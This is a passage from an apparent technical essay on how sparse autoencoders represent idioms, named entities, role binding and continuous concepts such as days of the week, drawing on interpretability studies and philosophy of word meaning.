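A test should use groups of idioms that share a meaning, such as "kick the bucket", "bite the dust" and "buy the farm" for dying, and "a piece of cake" and "a walk in the park" for something easy. Each idiom needs a figurative context, a literal context and a version with one word replaced, such as "kicked the pail". The context has to come before the idiom, or it can't affect the vector at "bucket". The replaced version should follow the same contexts, to check whether a "death" latent might be active at "bucket" only because an earlier sentence mentioned a dying man.

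The analyst would choose the latents for death using plain sentences such as "He died" and "She passed away last year", not idioms. Choosing them on the idioms themselves could too easily turn up a latent that only detects the string. Following *Sparse Readout Prism*, the analyst could take the eight latents that best separate sentences about death from other sentences, with shuffled labels as a control. The analyst would then test whether those latents are more active at the end of "kicked the bucket" than at the end of "kicked the pail".

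If the death latents stay inactive, a linear probe can help explain why. The analyst trains a probe $w$ for death on the same plain sentences and first checks that it gives a higher score to "kicked the bucket" than to "kicked the pail". If it doesn't, there may be no linear representation of death for the SAE to find at that layer, or the idiom may use a different one from the plain verb. If it does, let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations at "bucket" and "pail", $z_i$ and $z'_i$ the latents' values, and $e$ and $e'$ the parts of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The difference between the probe's scores then splits exactly into

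$$w^\top(h - h') = \sum_i (z_i - z'_i)\, w^\top v_i \;+\; w^\top(e - e').$$

Each term in the sum except the last is one latent's contribution to the difference. Suppose the total is 4. If the death latents contribute 3, the SAE represents the idiom much as it represents the plain verb. If a latent specific to "kick the bucket" contributes 3, it has probably absorbed part of the direction for death. If the last term is 3, the model represents death in the idiom, but the SAE has mostly failed to capture it.

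An intervention would test whether the model uses these latents. The analyst could switch off the death latents at "bucket" and measure Oh and colleagues' figurative and literal scores, then add the same latents at "pail" and see whether the figurative score rises. The control should use other latents that are active at the same token and layer and contribute about as much to the activation. The analyst could also repeat the intervention at the first token after the idiom, since the figurative reading seems to pass through it.

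Several layers need testing because the correct result may differ between layers. If Gemma-2-2B processes context as Llama-3.2-1B seems to, a death latent could be active in an early layer even after the sentence about the vending machine, then weaken in later layers as attention brings in the context. This early activity wouldn't be an SAE error, since the model itself would have briefly represented the figurative meaning.

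The idioms should also vary in how often they occur in ordinary text. If the probe detects death in both common and rare idioms but the latents contribute only for the common ones, the problem would be the dictionary's coverage, and a larger dictionary might solve it. If the latents miss even common idioms that the probe detects, and larger dictionaries don't help, that would be much better evidence that SAEs have a particular difficulty with non-compositional meaning.

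## Named entities

"Kick the bucket" can be paraphrased as "die", but "Einstein" has no obvious paraphrase. In the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name's meaning is not a list of attributes. If "Einstein" meant "the physicist who discovered relativity", then Einstein would have had to be a physicist. But he could have become a violinist instead and still been Einstein. Speakers can also be wrong about him. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein, not a true belief about somebody else. On Kripke's account, a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that leads back to whoever first gave the person that name.

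A language model still needs Einstein's attributes to predict texts about him, so its vector for his name could consist of attributes even if Kripke is right about what the name means. An analyst would want to know whether the vector also contains something specific to Einstein. A model that stored only "famous", "German" and "physicist" would confuse him with Max Planck, who fits all three.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

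Leask and colleagues developed two relevant methods. In one, SAE stitching, they add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary was missing. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered the latent's information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually reduced the smaller SAE's error if the latent's cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this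 latent was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the second-smallest's was 0.29 higher.

If a small dictionary has latents for "scientist" and "German" but none for Einstein, adding an Einstein latent might reduce the error on texts about him. That would show that the small dictionary's attributes don't fully describe him. It wouldn't show that something other than attributes is missing, since the dictionary might lack a latent for "violinist".

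### Taking the Einstein latent apart

The second method is to train an SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents, instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues call this a meta-SAE. If $v_E$ is the direction of the Einstein latent, the meta-SAE approximates it as

$$v_E \approx a + c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2 + \dots,$$

where $a$ is a learned offset, each $m_j$ is the direction of a "meta-latent", and most of the strengths $c_j$ are zero. The training data were the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them per direction. That is one meta-latent for every 21 latents, so most meta-latents have to represent something that many latents share.

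Three of the published decompositions are:

| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Einstein | science; fame; astronomy; German; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | playing sport; an initial R; Ireland; leagues; actions in general |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

These are a mixture of facts, loose associations and spelling. Californian cities probably appear because texts about Android often mention Google and Silicon Valley, but they aren't part of what "Android" means. Training for sparsity still favors including such associations. If the model represents "scientist" and "German" whenever a text mentions Einstein, the SAE can include both in the Einstein latent's direction and leave their own latents off, just as the "short" latent absorbed "starts with S". The decomposition is therefore evidence about what regularly accompanies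 the name in the model's activations, which is compatible with Kripke's argument about what the name means.

To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the parts are related to the whole, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong descriptions came from random latents. The labels "science" and "German" are enough to distinguish a latent for Einstein from one for rugby, but not from one for Planck. Using other physicists as the wrong answers would test whether the parts identify Einstein.

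The meta-latents also don't seem to be more fundamental than ordinary latents. Many closely resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar directions from that SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. In effect, the meta-SAE describes the latents of a large dictionary using those of a small one.

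### What the parts leave out

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions. That figure is an average over all the latents, most of which presumably aren't for names, so it doesn't show that the other 45% contains whatever is individual about each entity. There are also more ordinary explanations for the unexplained variance.

One possible explanation is that four meta-latents are too few. Suppose a latent's direction is exactly the sum of $n$ equally strong, perpendicular attributes. The best $k$ of them explain a fraction $k/n$ of its squared length. With four active meta-latents and seven attributes, which is not many for a famous person, that fraction is 57%. This is very close to the reported average, even though the direction contains only attributes.

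Some of the Einstein latent's direction may also be noise from one training run, because SAEs trained from different random starts learn partly different dictionaries.

If a component belongs to Einstein alone, it is almost certainly in the unexplained part too, because a meta-SAE with one entry for every 21 latents would rarely have an entry for something that only one latent contains. The experiment therefore can't distinguish such a component from noise or from attributes that the meta-SAE had no room for.

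Bussmann and colleagues used the same measure to compare SAE designs. For their largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in a standard SAE's directions but only 42% in a Matryoshka SAE's. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that the Matryoshka SAE's latents share less information. This seems plausible given its lower absorption rate, but noisier directions would also have lowered the figure.

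An analyst could distinguish between the explanations by training several SAEs from different random starts and subtracting the meta-SAE's reconstruction from each one's Einstein latent. Noise should differ between runs, so if the remainders agree, the analyst could allow more meta-latents to see whether the remainder splits into further attributes. Anything left should be larger in texts about Einstein than in texts about Planck, including texts that describe Einstein without naming him, because otherwise it may only represent the spelling of his name. The analyst could then replace this component at "Planck" with its value at "Einstein" and ask the model where the man was born. If the answer changes from Kiel to Ulm, the component probably helps the model retrieve facts about the individual.

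### Penalizing latents that come apart

The penalty that *MetaSAEs* proposes for decomposable latents comes from a small meta-SAE, which trains alongside the main SAE. For latent $i$, the penalty is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v_i - \hat v_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction $v_i$, and $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. In the main experiment, $\sigma^2$ was 1. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is then 1 if the meta-SAE reconstructs it perfectly, 0.61 if half of its squared length is missing, and 0.37 if all of it is.

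This could affect an Einstein latent in two ways. The latent might lose its "scientist" and "German" components and keep only what is specific to him, while separate latents represent those attributes. This would be close to ideal for an analyst, but each mention of Einstein would require more active latents. Alternatively, if the model's activations represent him only as a sum of attributes, the latent might disappear. The paper suggests that Einstein may still be worth a dictionary entry, but doesn't report what happened to any latent for a person.

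The examples it does report are words with several uses. In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" covered both food and web browsers, and the penalty led to a separate latent for each. A latent for "flash" likewise split into one for sudden events and one for Adobe Flash, the web software. Adobe Flash is the only named entity among these examples, and the penalty seems to have given it its own latent instead of breaking it into "software" and "browser". However, the Gemma SAEs hadn't finished training.

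Overall, the benefits were small. In the main experiment, on GPT-2 Large, a score for how well labels predict a latent's activations rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE, and the reconstruction error was 9.3% higher.

### Latents for people and places

The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet include latents for Einstein, Rosalind Franklin, Amelia Earhart and many other people. These latents respond to descriptions of the person as well as to the name. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active latent on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language tested, and it responded to pictures of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text. This is much better evidence that the latent represents the bridge than a list of English passages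 containing its name would be.

The bridge's name also shows that a dictionary doesn't have to choose between the whole and its parts. At the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents were for:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself;
- the word "bridge" in several languages;
- words in phrases that include "Golden Gate";
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges;
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

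A person's attributes can have their own latents too. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and ablated latents to see which ones raised the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt was instead about his team's biggest rival, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered most, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a latent for a person can coexist with separate latents for facts about him, and that the model can use just the facts a question requires.

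Whether an entity gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it occurs. For elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had about an even chance of containing a latent for a concept whose frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, though Sonnet could list them all.

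An SAE can still represent a rarer entity by its attributes. As Templeton and colleagues point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. So the dictionary might describe a minor physicist by a list of attributes but give Einstein an entry of his own. On Kripke's account, both names refer in the same way, and the difference in how the dictionary represents them reflects only how famous the two people are.

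Templeton and colleagues also set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest natural value, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction can influence what the model writes about, but values that large never occur in ordinary use.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Some latents respond to whether the model can recall facts about an entity, regardless of which entity it is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Gemma 2, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For every latent, they then compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. If these fractions are $f^{\text{known}}$ and $f^{\text{unknown}}$, the score for a latent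 that detects known names is

$$s = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}.$$

They scored each latent on four types of entity and selected the one with the highest minimum score. For unknown names, they reversed the sign of the scores and selected a latent in the same way. This favours latents that work for names in general.

The known-entity latent responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". All four phrases are compositional in English, but only the first two are familiar titles. The latents evidently track something about whole names, although the changed word alone could explain the difference in these pairs. A stricter test would swap parts between known names, as in the earlier example of "kicked the dust" and "bit the bucket". A latent active on "Kobe Bryant" and "LeBron James" but not on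 "Kobe James" or "LeBron Bryant" would be responding to an interaction term.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made it decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many more than without steering. Strengthening the known-entity latent made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. In the base model, attention heads that retrieve an entity's attributes attended less to its name when the unknown-entity latent was stronger. This suggests that these latents help control whether later layers look up facts.

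### Steering and normal use

These interventions added a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same latents matter at the values they normally take. They first confirmed that the published steering works: it raised the share of unknown-entity questions that Gemma declined from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by just 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while the much higher value that steering produces raised it by 12 points.

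Che and Li also copied natural latent values between paired questions, using 148 pairs with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma declined the unknown-entity questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value into the matching known-entity questions reproduced only 12% of that difference, a net change of about five answers. Copying the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%. Copying in the other direction removed 7% of the difference for the unknown-entity latent and 20% for the known-entity latent. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

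Familiarity may still have an influence despite the weak results. Che and Li repeated the test in Gemma with a direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names. Removing the unknown value of this direction eliminated 61% of the difference in declined answers, but copying it into known-entity questions reproduced only 27%. In a Llama model, copying reproduced 89% but removal eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other components compensated. Familiarity therefore seems to matter in both models, but the single latents that detect it in Gemma account for little of its effect.

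Other work from 2026 also indicates that detecting unfamiliar names is easier than establishing how the model uses that information. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a familiarity direction raised refusals from 24% to 100% for known entities and lowered them from 73% to 0% for unfamiliar ones. Random directions of the same length damaged the text and produced no refusals. But in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that perfectly detected invented places such as "Norlandia" but pushed the output towards making up an answer. Removing this direction left the model's predictions essentially unchanged.

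A model may also recognize a name but get the facts wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish language models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. In all four, linear probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. But the smallest model answered consistently and correctly about none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. Across all the models, only two of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes were refusals. An analyst therefore can't infer from an active known-entity latent that the model has the facts, or from an active unknown-entity latent that it will decline to answer.

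Che and Li's most direct experiment on names used pairs of names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 such pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher on average when a question used the common name instead of the rare one. The common names also increased the known-entity latent. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the latent's value recovered none. The vector at the name therefore contains what the model needs to retrieve the facts, but the known-entity latent doesn't carry it.

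## Word order, roles and continuous concepts

"The chef will see the actor" is fully compositional, and all its words are common enough to have their own latents. But the same latents would be active for "The actor will see the chef", so a list of active latents doesn't show who sees whom. Binding means representing which item fills which role, and compositional sentences depend on it much more than idioms do.

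A plain sum of vectors also leaves out order, as in the earlier example of "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. A network could tell these apart by having a separate vector for every combination of number and position, such as "7 in third place". But the vectors for "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" would then be as unrelated as any other two, and nothing the network learned about one would carry over to the other.

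### Binding with tensor products

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, keep that connection. Each item has the same vector in every position, and each position or grammatical role has its own vector. Multiplying every number in an item's vector by every number in a role's vector binds the item to the role and produces a table of numbers. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives the full representation.

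Suppose that chef = (2, 1), actor = (1, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). For "The chef will see the actor", leaving out the verb, the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the reversed sentence, it is

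$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column, (3, 4), is just chef + actor, so it is the same for both sentences. The second column tells them apart.

Reading an item back out is called unbinding. It requires a vector whose dot product with the wanted role is 1 and with every other role is 0. For the subject, that vector is (1, −1), and multiplying the first table by it gives

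$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the vector for "chef". The same multiplication on the second table gives (1, 3), or "actor". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

A network's internal state is a single vector, not a table. So Zhang and McCoy write the table out as one long list and let a learned matrix $W$ and offset $b$ turn it into a vector of the right size:

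$$h \approx b + W\,\mathrm{vec}\Bigl(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Bigr).$$

Here $f_i$ is an item, $r_i$ is its role, and "vec" stands for writing out the table as a list.

### Fitting the formula to real networks

Zhang and McCoy first studied small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single state vector. They had trained these networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They fitted the formula to the state after the last number, then replaced that state with the fitted vector before the network produced its output. On average, the output was still correct for 99.97% of sequences. The formula explained 94% of the variance in the states on average, but only 83% for one of the reversing networks. That network's outputs were also all correct, so whatever the formula missed doesn't seem to matter for the task.

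They then used 29,645 sentences with the same form as "the chef will see the actor", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula had an $R^2$ between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the vectors at the full stop in three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models scored lower because nothing in their training specifically requires the vector at the full stop to represent the whole sentence.

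These fits are weaker evidence for tensor products than they look. There were only 82 different words, and each word's vector had at least 128 numbers, so the word vectors could all be linearly independent. If they are, $W$ can assign any vector to each pair of word and role, and the formula just adds a freely chosen vector for each of the subject, verb and object. A high $R^2$ shows that the three contributions combine by addition, but not that "chef" as subject has anything in common with "chef" as object.

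An experiment in the paper's appendix is better evidence. Zhang and McCoy left some pairs out of the data used for fitting, so that "professor", for example, occurred as an object but never as a subject. On sentences containing the missing pairs, the average $R^2$ for the three embedding models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. Freely chosen vectors couldn't match these sentences so well, because the fit would have had no data about "professor" as a subject. For the number sequences, the fitted vectors still produced the right output 94% of the time on average, though only 82% for one network. Zhang and McCoy don't report this test for the language models, so the case for shared word vectors is weakest there.

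### Probes and latents for each role

Unbinding is a linear operation, so a linear probe can perform it. Zhang and McCoy built probes from the fitted formula, without training them. Such a probe approximately reverses $W$, unbinds one role and compares the result with each word's vector. For Qwen3-8B, it identified the subject in 99.7% of test sentences, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe.

The constructed probes also failed where trained ones did. In one network that reversed sequences perfectly, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7% of the time, and the constructed probe 57.3%. The network could still recover that number, presumably using nonlinear steps that a probe lacks. An analyst who relied on the probe might wrongly conclude that the network had mostly lost it.

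They also constructed an SAE with 159 latents, one for each pair of word and role (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). It explained 96% of the variance on average. So an SAE can represent who sees whom without a latent for each of the 29,645 sentences. But such a dictionary doesn't indicate that "chef as subject" and "chef as object" involve the same word, so the analyst has to work that out from the labels.

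This scheme works because each sentence has exactly one subject and one object. Separate latents for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" would all be active for both "a blue square and a red circle" and "a red square and a blue circle". If a model represents both objects in one vector, a composed latent for "blue square" would distinguish the two phrases. Composed latents can therefore carry information about binding, even though they often seem to be a side effect of the sparsity penalty. SAE designs that discourage them may lose some of that information.

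### Who did what to whom

All the sentences in Zhang and McCoy's fits are active, so the role they call "subject" could be the grammatical subject, the person who acts, or simply the first noun. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these possibilities. It compares sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that describes the same event ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that swaps the roles ("The author saved the lawyer").

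In four older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, the similarity between sentence vectors depended on grammar rather than on who saved whom. People's judgements of similarity didn't show this pattern. Denning and colleagues found little information about roles in any subset of the hidden units, but some attention heads captured roles reliably in both active and passive sentences.

The two sets of results are compatible because a vector can distinguish the first noun from the second without representing which one acted. An analyst who needs to know who acted should therefore test any "subject" latent on passive sentences, and may do better to look at attention heads.

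Models may also keep track of people and their attributes with something like numbered slots. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studied generated texts about several entities, each with several attributes, and reports that a small linear subspace of the activations represents each attribute's entity and relation as a pair of index numbers. If an SAE had a latent for "second entity", the passages that activated it most would have no topic in common, so the usual method of labelling latents from such passages would probably fail.

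### Duplicate concepts and missing combinations

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, argue that binding could produce both false positives and false negatives in a dictionary. Suppose that a model represents an ordered pair of items as

$$r = x + Ay,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the items' vectors and the matrix $A$ marks the second position. If $A$ is something like a random rotation, the direction $v$ for a concept in $x$ will be nearly perpendicular to the direction $Av$ for the same concept in $y$. An SAE would then learn two latents for every concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". They are false positives in the sense that the dictionary seems to contain twice as many concepts as the model has. Zhang and McCoy's constructed SAE fits this description, since each of the 77 occupations has two latents.

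Echoes could also cause trouble when an analyst tries to change a model's behaviour. If a layer adds a rotated copy of the previous token's features to each position, a probe for toxic content might learn only the rotated direction, $Av$, because the previous word was toxic in its training examples. The probe could predict toxic text well, but subtracting $Av$ would remove only the information about the previous word and leave the current word's toxicity in place.

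False negatives could arise if a model binds features to one another with tensor products. With $m$ features, there are $m^2$ possible pairs, so 10,000 features would give 100 million. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may both be common enough to get latents, but "inspiring architecture" may be too rare. A model could also link a person to an attribute by adding the same arbitrary vector to both, and use a different vector in every text, which would leave no recurring direction for an SAE or a probe to learn.

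Wattenberg and Viégas describe these arguments as conjectural, but it should be possible to test for echoes. If a single matrix maps the directions of many latents to those of their apparent duplicates, the duplicates are probably echoes. The analyst could also learn from the matrix how the two sets of latents are related.

Idioms are much easier to handle than binding. If a dictionary can't represent "kick the bucket", one more latent can fix that. Adding latents can also be tried for binding, but their number grows with every new pairing, and the analyst still can't tell from the list which latents share a word or a role. For that, the analyst needs the structure between latents, such as the matrix $A$ or the unbinding vectors.

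### Combinations that models get wrong

Even if an analyst finds the right latents for both parts of a combination, the model itself may fail to combine them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict these failures from the directions of the parts alone. For a set $S$ of directions $a_i$, their measure of interference is

$$\max_{i \in S}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S,\; j\neq i}|\cos(a_i, a_j)|.$$

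With two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine similarity, so it is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are the same.

One test used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues kept only questions where the model could answer both steps separately (who wrote *1984*, and when George Orwell was born). They took the model's activation at the end of each single-step question and subtracted the average for similar questions, because otherwise the angles between activations mostly reflected the type of question. When they grouped the combined questions by interference, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell as interference rose. The correlation was −0.855, but it is between group averages, so interference predicts accuracy on any one question much less reliably.

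Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in two larger models and in small networks trained to follow commands built from words like "jump" and "twice". They also found it when they asked models for facts in other languages. In those tests, they measured the interference between the English version of the question and a set of directions for the target language. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B in Chinese, and they suggest that this model may represent facts directly in Chinese and so have less to combine.

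They measured the angles but didn't change them, so something else could make these combinations hard. For instance, questions about closely related things may involve directions that are closer together and also be more confusing for other reasons. Still, an analyst who sees active latents for both parts shouldn't assume that the model has combined them correctly, especially if their directions are close.

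### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts have an inner structure that a single direction can't represent. The days of the week are the standard example, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define what it means for such a feature to be irreducible. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits in one of two ways:

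- into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for a list of places;
- into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog if each breed has its own direction.

If neither is possible, the feature is irreducible. Suppose that day $d$, counting from Monday as 0, lies at $(\cos(2\pi d/7), \sin(2\pi d/7))$. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78). The coordinates aren't independent, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0. They also aren't active only at separate times, since both are active on Tuesday. Real activations satisfy the conditions for splitting only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them.

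An SAE would probably use many latents for this circle even though it has only two dimensions. Latent activations can't be negative, so two latents can reach only the points between their directions, and covering the whole circle takes at least three. With three evenly spaced latents, a point midway between two of them needs activations that sum to 2, but the sum would be only 1 if that point had its own latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one latent per day, and latents for neighbouring days will have fairly similar directions.

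Engels and colleagues used this similarity to search for irreducible features. They grouped each SAE's latents by cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. They found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving the day's vector to a different point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

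More recent work limits what one can conclude from the circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating halfway round the circle. When they patched the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model seems to read the month from the circle and then do the calculation in a different format.

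The space between the days may not represent anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that it was at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

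Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". These mostly moved the vector towards the centre of the circle rather than towards the other day. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, an SAE with seven latents for the days misses only their order, a smaller loss than the circle first suggested. But days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

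### How SAEs cover a continuous concept

Temperature doesn't come in seven separate values, so it is a harder test. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts of this kind, including colour, age and years. A model's vectors for them tend to lie along a smooth curve or surface, which the paper calls a manifold. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE could represent one:

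- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, and their activations vary smoothly along it.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own stretch, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

On artificial data with known shapes, capture worked best when about four latents could be active at once. The shapes shattered with fewer and became diluted with more.

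Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and none captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. They interpret this as dilution, meaning that the geometry is still present but spread over many latents.

Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. This is a sensible way to break up a written number, but it represents time poorly because neighbouring years such as 1989 and 1990 can share neither a last digit nor a decade. An analyst who looked at only one last-digit latent might label it "years ending in 9" and not realise that it is part of a timeline.

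Scattered latents also make interventions harder. Suppose Monday and Tuesday each have a latent of length 1 on the circle described above, and an analyst wants to change Monday to Tuesday. Adding the Tuesday latent to Monday's vector gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in direction and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. The analyst also has to remove the Monday latent. With a diluted shape, the same change could involve adjusting dozens of latents.

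The analyst therefore needs to know which latents belong to the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping latents, using three each for colours, days and temperature. The similarity of the latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, didn't separate the three groups clearly. Patterns of activity separated them better, because latents for one shape tend either to be active together or to exclude each other.

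Bhalla and colleagues then applied a method based on these patterns to a whole dictionary, without specifying which concepts to look for. It found groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the method a workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

A larger dictionary is less likely to help with continuous concepts than with idioms. If "kick the bucket" gets its own latent, an analyst can interpret that latent on its own. Extra latents for temperature may only divide the curve into shorter stretches, and the analyst would still have to discover that the latents form a scale and put them in order.

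## Whether features are the parts of word meanings

A latent for one range on a temperature scale is hard to interpret without the latents for the neighboring ranges. Some philosophers think every word is like this, because its meaning depends on the rest of the language. Others think a word's meaning is made up of simpler meanings, and still others think it has no parts and doesn't depend on other words. SAEs provide new evidence in this old dispute because they split a word's vector into pieces that often have sensible labels.

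The dispute matters for non-compositional expressions because most of them are ordinary words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) describes words as the smallest units that have a non-compositional meaning and can stand alone. People have to learn "die" as a whole, just like "kick the bucket". If latents are the parts of word meanings, they could also be the parts of an idiom's meaning.

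### Decomposition, atomism and holism

Decomposition is the view that word meanings consist of simpler meanings. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed such a theory in 1963. Begley explains that it breaks each sense of a word down into "atomic concepts". "Bachelor", for example, would consist of "adult", "unmarried" and "male".

Fodor later rejected decomposition in favour of atomism, the view that each word has its meaning independently of all the others. (The atomic concepts of 1963 belong to decomposition, despite their name.) He called his version "informational atomism", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. Atomists usually explain meaning by causes, so that "dog" means dogs because of how dogs cause people to use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) points out that this works less well for words such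 as "unless" and "quickly".

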